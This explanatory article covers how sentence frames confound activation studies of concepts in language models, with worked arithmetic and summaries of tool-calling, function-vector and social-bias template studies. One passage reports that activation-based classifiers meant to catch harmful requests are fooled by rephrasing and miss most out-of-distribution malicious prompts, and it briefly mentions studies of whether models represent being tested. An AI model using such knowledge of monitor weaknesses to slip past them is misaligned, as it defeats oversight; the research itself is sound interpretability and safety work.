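# Prompt templates as a confound in activation studies of concepts

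## What an activation study of a concept contrast compares

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers study to learn how the model represents things like truth, harm or abstractness. One common method, a concept contrast, compares the activations for two sets of concepts. For example, a researcher puts abstract nouns and concrete nouns into a short sentence opening such as "X is", records the activations for every prompt, and measures how far the two groups differ. The fixed words around the noun are the frame, which papers also call a template or wrapper.

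Activations depend on everything in the prompt, including the template, the other words on each side of the contrast, and the number of words. A difference in activations between the two groups may therefore have little to do with the concepts, and a real difference between the concepts may be missed because the groups' activations look alike.

### "Limestone is" inside the model

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 3, a family of openly released models from Google DeepMind, has a vocabulary of 262,000 entries (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Common words are usually one token and rarer words are split into pieces, so "Limestone is" might become "Lim", "estone" and " is" (the split is illustrative and varies between tokenizers). Gemma 3 also expects a special marker at the start of every text, which makes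 four tokens for two words. In *Does GPT-2 represent controversy?*, an independent researcher ran 20 prompts of the form "X is" through GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI. The prompts all had the same number of words, but most ranged from three to five tokens.

Each token then gets a vector of its own, with 768 numbers in the example that *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) works through. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention brings in information from other positions, a small network (the MLP) processes each position separately, and both add their output to the vector that is already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

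h(layer) = h(layer − 1) + attention update + MLP update.

An activation is the vector at one token after one layer. The prompt "Limestone is" has four tokens, so a model with twelve layers and 768 numbers per vector produces 48 activations for it, or nearly 37,000 numbers. The researcher compares only some of these, choosing a layer and a read-out position, which is the token (or set of tokens) whose activations will represent the prompt.

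Studies most often read activations at the last token because of how attention works. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The activations at "Lim" and "estone" are the same whether the text continues with "is" or "was quarried here", while the activation at a final "is" can carry information from the whole prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models represent the fact that someone is testing them, reads the last token by default. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) compared the last token with an average over all tokens, using sentences in English, Serbian and Russian, and kept the last token because related sentences separated cleanly from unrelated ones only there.

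### Why the last token mostly predicts the next word

The information can collect at the last token, but training does not reward the model for summarising it there. At every position, training rewards the model only for giving high probability to the token that came next. At the final layer, the model normalises the activation and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The final activation therefore has to separate likely next tokens from unlikely ones.

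Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, illustrate the consequence with two sentences. One is about a merger and ends with a CEO announcing that the deal was done; the other is about a patient and ends with a surgeon announcing that the procedure was done. Just before "done", the same few words ("done", "complete", "successful") could come next in both sentences. They argue that the final-layer activations at that point may therefore be close together, even though the sentences share almost no subject matter. They also tested whether activations averaged over tokens could match the beginning of a long document to its own ending. Matching worked well in the earliest layers, then quickly got worse and only partly recovered. This is consistent with their argument, although the test measures something slightly different.

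Middle layers are less tied to the next word than the last layer is. *Future Lens* (2023) found that the immediate next token is easiest to predict from the last layer, while the tokens after it are easiest to predict from the middle layers. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) cites earlier work in which intermediate layers often outperformed the final one across 32 tasks that need a good summary of a text. The claim in this subsection's heading is therefore strong for the last layer but much weaker for the middle layers.

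A likely next word after "Limestone is" is "a", as in "a sedimentary rock". "Immigration is" could easily continue with "a" too, which may be one reason two such prompts can look too alike to study. The GPT-2 experiment is consistent with this explanation. The next-word predictions did not differ between categories of concept, and the activations were so similar across all pairs of prompts that the raw comparison was useless. The researcher suspected that the shared "X is" structure was the cause, which is reasonable, but five prompts per category are too few to establish it.

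Some researchers make use of the same fact. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* describes PromptEOL, a method that leaves a sentence unchanged but wraps it in a template ending with "means in one word:". The next word then has to summarize the sentence, so the last token's activation becomes a usable representation of it without further training.

### The measures

Cosine similarity compares two activations by the angle between them. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a dot product of 99 and the product of their lengths is 101, so their cosine similarity is about 0.98, even though their second coordinates are opposites.

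A large component that both vectors share can outweigh a small component on which they differ. The same arithmetic applies to real activations, which have hundreds of coordinates or more.

Jaccard similarity works on something else, the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is an auxiliary network that researchers train, after the fact, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a very large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. They define the two halves of the network as

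f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

Here x is the activation and f(x) is a list of weights, far longer than x, in which the function σ sets nearly every entry to zero and leaves none negative. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from them. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the number of non-zero weights. Each direction is an SAE feature, and a feature is active on a prompt when its weight is above zero. (McDougall and colleagues prefer the word "latent", since a learned direction need not match any concept a person would name.)

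Another language model usually writes a feature's label, a short description based on the texts that activate the feature most strongly. These labels call for some caution, because Karne found that features with labels about content failed to respond to the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as within English.

The Jaccard similarity of two prompts is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on either. If each prompt activates 12 features and they share 4, there are 20 distinct features and the similarity is 4/20, or 0.2.

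Karne measured Jaccard overlap for 300 sentences on the largest Gemma 3 model, averaging over its layers. An English sentence scored 0.63 with its English paraphrase, 0.39 with a Russian paraphrase, and 0.13 with an unrelated Russian sentence. Unrelated text therefore does not score zero, and rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning removes more than a third of the overlap.

The remaining measures work on groups of prompts. A difference-of-means direction is the average activation of one group minus the average of the other. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) computes it at the last token. For example, if abstract prompts average (2, 5) and concrete prompts average (2, 1), the direction is (0, 4).

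The method is attractive because whatever the two sides have in common cancels. Anything that differs between them remains, whatever the reason for the difference. If the abstract prompts also happen to be longer, some of the difference of 4 may come from length.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from activations. It learns a weight for each coordinate and gives each activation a score. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a difference of means depends only on the group averages, whereas a logistic-regression probe (the standard linear kind) uses every training activation to find a direction that separates the groups well. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) adds that the probe finds the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, while the difference of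 means finds the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and these need not be the same. Many studies use the difference of means itself as the probe, without training one, as *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked positive case scores above a randomly picked negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. For example, if the positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and the negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

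An AUROC of 1.0 shows that the two sets of prompts differ in some way that a linear score can detect, but that difference may not be the concept.

### The concept word, the frame and confounds

In "Limestone is", the concept word is "Limestone" and the frame is everything else. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which studies Anthropic's Claude models, puts each of 50 random words into the frame "Tell me about X." and reads the activation at the token just before the model's reply. It then subtracts the average activation for other words in the same frame and uses the result as the word's vector. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) says that the paired sentences in a two-sided contrast should ideally be identical except for the token that carries the concept.

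Few contrasts meet that ideal. Most contain a confound, which is anything other than the concept that affects the measurement and could account for the result. In studies of whether models represent being tested, for example, the test prompts typically came from benchmarks, with rigid layouts such as multiple choice, while the everyday prompts were casual chat. A probe that separates the two sets could be detecting either the test context or the layout, and its accuracy can't show which. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) therefore crosses the two factors, using prompts of both layouts in both contexts.

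Concept contrasts have three confounds of their own. The first is the frame, because prompts look similar when they share one and different when they don't, whatever concept word fills the slot. The second is a lexical gap, a difference in vocabulary between the two sides that the concept does not require, as when every abstract prompt happens to contain the word "argument". The third is length. Extra tokens move the read-out position and give attention more text to draw on, so length alone can make a set of longer prompts differ from a set of shorter ones.

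In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that sentence form confounded a contrast between malicious and harmless requests. They trained classifiers on last-token activations to tell the two apart, and accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases in the prompt mostly exceeded 95%. Then they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The activation classifiers correctly labelled these prompts harmless only 8% to 37% of the time. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests to remove the telltale phrasing, accuracy on the two datasets they report rose back to between 83% and 100%.

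These accuracies are measured at a fixed cut-off, and a change of phrasing can move every score to the same side of it while still leaving the malicious prompts ranked above the harmless ones. The experiment therefore shows that sentence form has a large effect on the score, but not that the activations contain no information about harm.

The harm a false result does depends on how the contrast is used. In studies that use contrasts to describe how a model organises meaning, a false result leads to a wrong theory. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) traced the vast majority of supposed reasoning features to particular tokens or short stretches of context, and found no genuine ones. Other studies use the difference of means as a steering vector, adding it to the activations while the model runs to push its output toward the concept. If the vector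 also contains sentence form or length, adding it changes those too, and a researcher may wrongly attribute the resulting effects to the concept. False results do the most harm in monitoring probes, because someone relies on the score to stop harmful requests. On malicious prompts from datasets outside their training, the classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested caught at most 43%, and in one case none. They also raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

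## How the sentence frame creates similarity or separation

Opposite concepts can have similar activations when their prompts share a sentence frame, and a single concept can look like two when it appears in different frames. Both effects follow from vector addition, which is easier to see when an activation is written as a sum of parts from the frame, the concept and the pairing of the two.

### The additive model

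Suppose a researcher puts every concept into every frame and reads one activation per prompt, always at the same layer and read-out position. The activation for concept c in frame f is then

h(c,f) = m + a_f + b_c + e_cf.

The term m is the average activation over all prompts. The frame effect a_f is the average over the prompts in frame f, minus m. The concept effect b_c is the average over the prompts containing concept c, minus m. The interaction e_cf is whatever remains, so the equation always holds. It is useful when the interaction is small, because the activation is then close to the sum of the mean, the frame effect and the concept effect.

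For example, suppose one coordinate is 7 for "Limestone is", 5 for "Immigration is", 3 for "Tell me about limestone" and 1 for "Tell me about immigration". The mean is 4. The frame "X is" adds 2 and "Tell me about X" subtracts 2, while limestone adds 1 and immigration subtracts 1. The mean and these effects account for every value, so there is no interaction. If the last value were 3 instead of 1, the mean would be 4.5, the frame effects would shrink to ±1.5 and the concept effects to ±0.5. Each prompt would then have an interaction of 0.5 or −0.5.

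Frames and concepts interact when a frame affects one concept differently from another. "She dropped the limestone" is ordinary, but "She dropped the immigration" is very odd. Anything the model computes about the oddness depends on both the frame and the word "immigration".

### One frame on both sides

When two concepts sit in the same frame, their activations have m + a_f in common. Call this shared part s and its length S. Ignore the interaction for now, and suppose that both concept parts have length B, are at right angles to s, and make an angle θ with each other. The dot product of the two activations is

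(s + b_1) · (s + b_2) = S² + B² cos θ,

since the cross terms are zero. Each activation has squared length S² + B², so the cosine similarity is

cos(h_1, h_2) = (S² + B² cos θ) / (S² + B²).

With a shared part of length 10 and concept parts of length 2, this comes to (100 + 4 cos θ)/104.

| Directions of the two concept parts | Cosine without the shared part | Cosine with the shared part |
|---|---|---|
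| Same direction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60° apart | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Right angle (unrelated) | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Exact opposites | −1.00 | 0.92 |

The shared part compresses cosine similarities from the range −1 to 1 into the range 0.92 to 1. A researcher who measured a similarity of 0.92 between "War is" and "Peace is" might conclude that the model barely distinguishes them, although their concept parts point in exactly opposite directions.

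The rows keep their order, but ranking pairs by raw cosine works only if all the concept parts have about the same length. Two unrelated concepts with parts of length 4 have a cosine of 100/116, or 0.86, which is lower than the 0.92 of the exact opposites. Under a shared frame, a low cosine can mean that the concept parts point in different directions or only that they are long.

A difference-of-means direction avoids this problem because subtracting the means cancels m + a_f. Most corrections for the frame use subtraction for the same reason. A shared frame therefore obscures a contrast mainly in measures that compare raw activations, such as cosine and Jaccard similarity.

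### A different frame on each side

Now suppose the abstract nouns all appear in "The idea of X is" and the concrete nouns in "A piece of X is". The difference between the group averages is

(a_1 − a_2) + (b_1 − b_2),

where b_1 and b_2 are the average concept effects of the two groups. If the frame difference has length 6 and the concept difference has length 2, at right angles to it, the squared distance between the groups is 36 + 4 = 40. The frames supply 90% of it. The groups look well separated, and they'd look almost as well separated if the concept difference were zero.

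The difference-of-means direction has the same error. If each prompt is written as a pair of coordinates, frame first and concept second, the abstract prompts are at (3, 1), the concrete ones are at (−3, −1), and the direction between them is (6, 2). Its cosine with the frame direction is about 0.95, but its cosine with the true concept direction is only 2/√40, or about 0.32. A classifier that takes the dot product with this direction scores the abstract prompts 20 and the concrete ones −20, for an AUROC of 1.0. If the researcher swaps the frames, the abstract nouns move to (−3, 1) and score −16, while the concrete nouns move to (3, −1) and score 16, so the classifier gets every prompt wrong. Something close to this happened when Wang and colleagues' classifiers flagged harmless "How to make a bread" prompts as malicious.

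The frame can also make raw cosines misleading. Suppose the shared part still has length 10 and consists of the mean (squared length 91) and a frame effect of length 3, while the second frame's effect has the same length but points the opposite way. The same concept then has a cosine of (91 − 9 + 4)/104, or 0.83, between the two frames. Exact opposites in one frame still have a cosine of 0.92, so "war" would look more similar to "peace" in its own frame than to "war" in the other.

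### Why a final "is" makes prompts alike

Prompts of the form "X is" produce activations at "is" that share a large component, partly because the activation before the first layer is the stored vector for "is", whatever X was. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position, which is the same for prompts with the same number of tokens. Attention then adds the noun's contribution.

At the last layer, the likely next words are much the same for almost any noun, because the model is about to produce a definition or description. The part of the activation that raises the scores of those words belongs to the frame effect. The differences between limestone and immigration matter more for later words, so the concept part can be small at this position without making the model's predictions much less accurate.

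If this explanation is right, concept parts should be longer where the next word depends on the concept. The tool-calling experiment described below partly tests this.

### High cosines between any two texts

A high cosine can also have nothing to do with the frame. In some models almost any two texts give activations that point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Kawin Ethayarajh described it in 2019 in earlier models, including GPT-2. In GPT-2's final layer, words picked at random from unrelated sentences had cosines close to 1.

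*APE* (2025) reports a narrower measurement on newer models. It compares keys, the vectors that attention uses to decide which positions to draw on, at the first tokens of different texts. Beyond the first layer, the keys were almost parallel in two 8-billion-parameter Llama models and had cosines between 0.8 and 0.9 in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. This is weak evidence about last-token activations, because concept studies don't compare keys and the first token of a text is an unusual position.

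In the additive model, m makes any two texts similar, and a_f adds further similarity between texts that share a frame. A study with a single frame cannot separate the two effects because it measures only their sum. With the numbers above, two unrelated concepts in frames whose effects are at right angles would have a cosine of 91/104, or 0.88, and a shared frame would raise it to 0.96. If the shared part came entirely from the mean, the cosine would be 0.96 in both cases. A researcher needs prompts from unrelated frames to determine which case applies to a given model.

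### Tool requests behind one long prefix

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, measured cosines under a frame much longer than "X is". Language models can act through tools, such as a weather service or a calendar, by writing the tool's name and some inputs. Each prompt contained the same list of 200 tools, followed by a request that called for one of them. Wu and colleagues read the last-layer activation at the final token, averaged it over a few requests per tool, and compared the 200 averages with one another. They then replaced the requests with 200 topics that called for no tool and kept the list. (A smaller version of this control used subjects such as Roman history and linguistics.)

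| Model | Two tools | Two topics | A tool and a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.916 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 0.927 | 0.963 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.873 | 0.947 | 0.855 |
| Qwen 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 0.792 | 0.945 | 0.779 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.922 | 0.943 | 0.892 |

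Base models are trained only to predict the next word in general text, while instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow requests. In the base version of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between a request for a tool and an unrelated topic is 0.002 below perfect.

The one-frame formula gives a rough estimate of the relative lengths behind these figures. The concept effects of 200 tools average to zero, so a typical pair of effects is nearly at right angles, and a mean cosine of r implies B/S = √((1 − r)/r). The concept part is therefore about 3% as long as the shared part at a mean cosine of 0.999, 20% at 0.960 (almost the same as in the worked example) and 51% at 0.792.

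The comparison includes no run without the tool list, so we don't know how much of the shared part comes from that list. The base Gemma models may give very high cosine similarities between any two texts.

The difference between tools and topics is consistent with the explanation of "is", that concept parts grow when the next word depends on the concept. After a tool request, an instruction-tuned model is about to name a tool, so the request determines the next word fairly tightly. A question about Roman history fits none of the listed tools. Tool pairs were more spread out than topic pairs in three of the four instruction-tuned models, by 0.15 in Qwen 3 4B, and the two were level in Gemma 3 4B. However, requests for tools and general topics also differ in other ways.

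Another experiment shows when the request reaches the last token. Wu and colleagues took two prompts that called for different tools and copied one layer's attention output at the last token from one run into the other. In Gemma 3 4B, this recovered none of the difference in the tools' scores at the first layer, 11% at layer 17, 44% at layer 23 and 4% at layer 33, the last. So the request's influence arrives in the middle of the network, where it adds to an activation that the frame has already shaped.

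The concept part, though small, can still matter. On a separate benchmark, Wu and colleagues assigned each request to the tool whose average activation had the highest cosine similarity to the request's activation. For base Gemma 3 4B, this picked the right tool 75% of the time. A small text encoder given only the request was right 81% of the time, so the activations may only reflect the request's subject. With a list of 15 tools, adding the scaled difference between two tools' average activations made instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B name the target tool in 56% of pairs, compared with none before. Random vectors of the same length switched the tool in at most 3 of 210 pairs in the models they examined in depth.

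The shared prefix affects SAE features in the same way. With 15 tools, an average request activated 41 features at layer 9 of Gemma 3 4B, and 37 features were active for every tool. Two requests with 41 features each would therefore have a Jaccard similarity of 37/45, or 0.82, even if their content added no overlap. At layer 29, an average request activated 59 features and only 16 were active for every tool, so the same calculation gives 0.16. In the much smaller Gemma 3 270M, it still gives about 0.61 at the deepest layer listed.

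Wu and colleagues also found a false positive that the prefix could have caused. In Gemma 3 4B, 36 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among the 200 tool averages, whereas random points would need about 167. The 200 topics behind the same list needed 39, so the low number for tools is not evidence of how the model organises tools in particular. In the other three models, the numbers for tools and topics clearly differed, but tools needed more directions in two models and fewer in one.

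Small changes to the frame can also affect the activation. For each of 15 requests, Wu and colleagues deleted the requested tool from the list and left the request unchanged. Across three models, the model named another listed tool instead in 35 cases. The last-layer activation after the deletion pointed to that replacement in 22 of these cases, while the activation before the deletion did so in only 7. The activation at the last token therefore does not represent the request alone. Each deletion was tested with only one request, so it is unclear whether the deletion acts as a frame effect or an interaction with the request.

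### Question format and function vectors

The tool experiments keep one frame and vary the content. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) varied both. Their concepts were seven relations between words, including antonym, cause and effect, and singular and plural. Each prompt gave a few solved examples of a relation ("hot" and "cold", say) and then a new word for the model to match in the same way. The prompts came in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. Four models processed 1,050 prompts, 50 for each combination of relation and format.

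The researchers studied parts of the activation called function vectors. Attention in each layer consists of several parallel heads, each of which adds a vector to the activation. To find the heads that matter for a task, the researchers changed a prompt's examples so that they no longer fit the relation, inserted a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs. Earlier work had found that adding an antonym function vector to a prompt as bare as "fast:" leads a model to answer "slow", which suggested that the vector represented the concept of an antonym.

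To test this, Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the cosine between the vectors of every pair of prompts. With 1,050 prompts there are 550,725 pairs.
2. Make a second matrix that has a 1 for each pair with the same concept and a 0 for every other pair.
3. Make a third matrix in the same way for format, with a 1 where both questions are open or both are multiple choice.
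4. Correlate the cosines with each of these matrices, using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values.

Writing one open and one multiple-choice prompt for each of two relations gives four prompts, which form six pairs. If the two same-format pairs have a cosine of 0.9 and the other four have 0, the cosines have a correlation of 1 with the format matrix and −0.5 with the concept matrix. If the two same-concept pairs had the 0.9 cosines instead, the two correlations would swap.

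The function vectors grouped by format. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same format had a mean cosine of 0.90 across all relations, while vectors for the same relation in different formats were nearly orthogonal. Under the additive model, the frame effect dominates these heads' outputs, and the concept part is roughly a third as long as the part shared within a format. A researcher who extracted "antonym" from multiple-choice prompts and "synonym" from open questions would find the two vectors almost unrelated, but two "antonym" vectors extracted from those formats would be almost unrelated too.

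Adding the vectors to the model shows what the format part contains. Opiełka and colleagues gave the model a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and asked about "salty". An antonym function vector from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions instead raised the probability of the beginnings of French words. The vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket, which appears at the start of multiple-choice answers, by 53 points. As with "is", the activation near the end of the prompt largely reflects what comes next.

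Prompts can differ in format in several ways. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) uses separate matrices for question type, answer type, language and whether the prompt contains the answer. Function vectors for antonyms and for categories stayed separate in open questions, even across languages, but merged in multiple choice. Multiple-choice prompts require a letter as the response and contain the answer, and both properties could contribute to the merging.

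The activations do contain the concept. When Opiełka and colleagues ranked heads by their correlation with the concept matrix, they obtained a mostly different set, with no overlap among the top five in any of the four models. The summed outputs of these heads clustered by relation across formats. Some of this clustering is guaranteed because they chose the heads for that property. The steering results are better evidence. In the "salty" example, the new vectors raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points when taken from the English, French and multiple-choice prompts. The vectors still carried some information about format, with a mean cosine of 0.55 within a format.

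Zero is often the wrong baseline for an RSA correlation. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared differences between water words, such as from icy to boiling water, with the matching differences between temperatures. The two distance matrices correlated at 0.62 in Gemma 2 2B. When they shuffled the labels at random, the correlation still averaged about 0.31, half the observed value, because the items were differences, and any two differences with a common endpoint are similar.

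### 1,036 concept pairs in five formats

Function vectors come from a few heads at the last token, so they may exaggerate the effect of format on activations in general. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test on whole activations in *From Stories to Features*. They had two language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as comforting and tormenting, with 1,000 stories on each side of a pair. For each pair, they averaged the activations over the words of each story, leaving out the first 50 tokens, and subtracted the mean of one side from the mean of the other.

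Scherbakov and colleagues ran every story in five formats: on its own, after a description naming both opposites, as a user's message, as the assistant's reply to "Generate a short story", and as the assistant's reply to a fuller request containing the description. In Qwen3-8B, the average cosine similarity between vectors from two formats ranged from 0.92 to 0.97, and the figures for Llama and Gemma models were similar. They conclude that the directions are not artefacts of any one prompt format.

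These high cosines do not show that the frame effect is small. The two sides of each pair always had the same format, so the subtraction had already removed it:

(m + a_f + b_1 + e_1f) − (m + a_f + b_2 + e_2f) = (b_1 − b_2) + (e_1f − e_2f).

If activations followed the additive model with no interaction, the vector would be the same in every format and all the cosines would be 1. The shortfall from 1 is therefore due to interaction, apart from some noise and, for some pairs of formats, a change of model. The first two formats used the base version, and the others used the instruction-tuned one. Noise should be minor, since every format used the same stories and vectors from two separate halves of the stories agreed at 0.994 or better.

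Among the formats that used the instruction-tuned model, the vectors from user messages had a cosine of 0.955 with those from plain replies and 0.924 with those from replies to the fuller request. If the interaction parts in two formats are equally long and at right angles to each other and to the concept difference, each is about 22% as long as the concept difference in the first comparison and 29% in the second. The additive model is a good first approximation here, but its error is too large to ignore in work that depends on exact directions.

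The interaction also has a pattern. Scherbakov and colleagues measured how each of the 1,036 vectors moved when the format changed, and found that ten directions accounted for 71% to 75% of the movement, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% for random movements. Each concept also tended to move in a similar direction under different changes of format, with cosines between 0.47 and 0.59. They call this a single shared shift. The shift does seem to be shared, but calling it "single" is a little strong given that it covers ten directions and the cosines are near 0.5.

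This shared shift differs from the frame effect, which moves both sides of a contrast equally and so cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The shift remains after the subtraction, so the format must have changed the difference between the two sides. Scherbakov and colleagues propose that a new format changes the register of the text (its style and level of formality) and that the directions encoding register rotate with it. If so, the interaction is a systematic effect on any contrast that involves register, and averaging over more stories in one format wouldn't remove it.

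The concepts that moved most support this, since they concern how a response is produced or presented. Examples are verbosity versus terseness, mentioning one's training versus avoiding the subject, and working backward from a goal. Emotional and physical contrasts hardly moved. On the study's measure of agreement between formats, where 1 is perfect agreement, comforting versus tormenting scored 0.98 in Qwen3-8B and verbosity versus terseness scored 0.93. A contrast between abstract and concrete nouns could move a lot or hardly at all, since abstract nouns tend to appear in more formal writing.

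These figures probably understate the interaction in short prompts. Each story was a few hundred words long, the format added little text around it, and the averaging covered only the story. In "X is", the frame is about half the text and includes the token whose activation the researcher reads. Small samples make the problem harder to detect. With eight stories on each side, two independently built vectors for the same pair had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, although they already separated new stories well, with median AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93. A study with that few prompts could report a convincing separation but be unable to detect a format effect of the size that Scherbakov and colleagues measured.

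## Choosing sentence frames and crossing them with concepts

In a crossed design, every concept appears in every frame, so each frame makes up the same share of the prompts on both sides of the contrast. Suppose frame f makes up a share p_f of the prompts on one side and q_f on the other. The difference between the two group averages then includes the term

Σ_f (p_f − q_f) a_f,

which is zero when the shares match. If 60% of the abstract prompts and 40% of the concrete ones use "X is", and the rest use "Tell me about X", a fifth of the difference between the two frame effects stays in the contrast.

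Crossing doesn't cancel interactions between frames and concepts, so it can't correct for a frame that suits one side better than the other. The researcher therefore has to choose the frames before building the grid, by listing candidates of several grammatical kinds, rejecting any whose own words favour one side, and checking that the rest read naturally with every concept.

### Kinds of frame

A copula frame such as "X is" links the concept to a description that hasn't come yet. It is short, it works with many nouns, and every prompt ends in the same token. Its main drawback, as described above, is that the concept can account for only a small part of the activation at the final "is". The noun also starts the sentence, so it needs a capital letter, and a tokenizer may split "Limestone" into pieces but keep " limestone" whole.

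Imperatives such as "Tell me about X." accept mass nouns, plurals and names, and they resemble messages that people send to chat models. However, the activation at the end of a request or a question partly reflects the reply the model is about to give. One of the 26 frames in *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022), a large set of prompts for finding social bias, is "What do you think about X?", where X is a plural noun phrase. It asks for an opinion, so it would suit political topics much better than types of rock.

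If the concept comes in the middle of a sentence, as in "She read about X yesterday", the next word doesn't have to begin a definition. But the last token may carry less information about the concept, and the other words add content of their own, in this case someone reading.

If the prompt is a bare word with no sentence frame, its last token is a piece of the concept word, so differences in spelling and tokenization directly affect the comparison. There is also no context to show which sense of an ambiguous word is meant, so "iron" could be a metal, an appliance or a verb.

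Natural sentences are closest to the text that models usually process. Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, compared natural sentences with templates in tests of gender and occupation. They found the results very sensitive to the design of the templates and recommended natural sentences. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) also acknowledges that a template's wording affects the result, and suggests randomly sampling a wider variety of sentences.

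Using natural sentences creates a new problem for activation contrasts, because the sentences differ in much more than the concept word. For example, sentences about limestone mention quarries and buildings, while those about immigration mention borders and governments. One compromise is to take a natural sentence, substitute every concept in turn, and keep the sentence only if all the versions still make sense. Rejected sentences can still be used later to check whether a direction from the crossed prompts also works in ordinary text.

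Each kind of frame has different weaknesses, so a set that mixes kinds is safer than the same number of variations on "X is". A later section covers how many frames it takes to support a claim.

### "Neutral" frames in tests of social bias

Researchers who measure social bias in language models once hoped that a sufficiently empty frame would have almost no effect of its own. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, adapted an existing test for single-word vectors to models that represent whole sentences. The test compares two sets of target words, such as European American and African American names, with two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w receives the score

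s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine with the words in A) − (mean cosine with the words in B),

and the test checks whether the two sets of targets score differently. To get sentences, May and colleagues put each word into frames such as "This is X", "X is here" and "X are things". They described these frames as "semantically bleached", meaning that they add little to the meaning of the inserted word.

The results gave them reason to doubt this. For the link between flowers or insects and pleasantness, the effect in BERT (an early Google model trained to fill in blanks) was 0.22 standard deviations with bare words and 0.62 in the frames. Only the second was statistically significant. Two very similar tests also gave different results in the frames. BERT's p-value was 0.00001 for the test linking gender with maths and art, and 0.14 for the one linking gender with science and art. May and colleagues suggested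 that the frames may not be as bleached as expected, though they also suspected that cosine similarity itself was the problem.

The design was not fully crossed either. The countable noun "caress" appeared in fourteen sentences, including "A caress is a thing" and "These are caresses". The mass noun "freedom" takes neither an article nor a plural, so it appeared only in "This is freedom" and a few similar sentences. If one attribute set has more countable nouns than the other, the two sets have different mixes of frames, and the frame effects don't cancel.

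In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) directly tested whether supposedly neutral sentence frames are neutral about gender. If they are, different frames should give higher bias scores to the same sets of professions. The researchers drew random sets of ten professions, scored each set in each frame, and correlated the scores between frames. Correlations among the nine supposedly neutral frames were often very weak and sometimes negative. Scores from "There is the X" and "The X is there" were slightly negatively correlated, even though the two frames contain the same words.

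Those scores came from the activation at a marker BERT uses to represent the whole text. Scores from bare words at the same marker also agreed only weakly with scores from the frames, so a bare word is not a neutral baseline. Agreement between frames improved when Delobelle and colleagues read the activation at the inserted word. This supports what *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) had argued, that whole-sentence representations introduce confounds that hide bias.

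Even changing the tense of a frame can change the measured bias. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested which traits RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, associates more with men than with women. With the frame "X is" followed by a trait, the model associated 22% of positive traits more with men. The figure was 67% with "was" and 6% with "can be described as". They also wrote 40 new versions of seven frames from a test of gender bias in sentiment analysis. Thirteen versions led to a different conclusion from the original. Nine lost a significant gender difference, three gained one and one reversed it.

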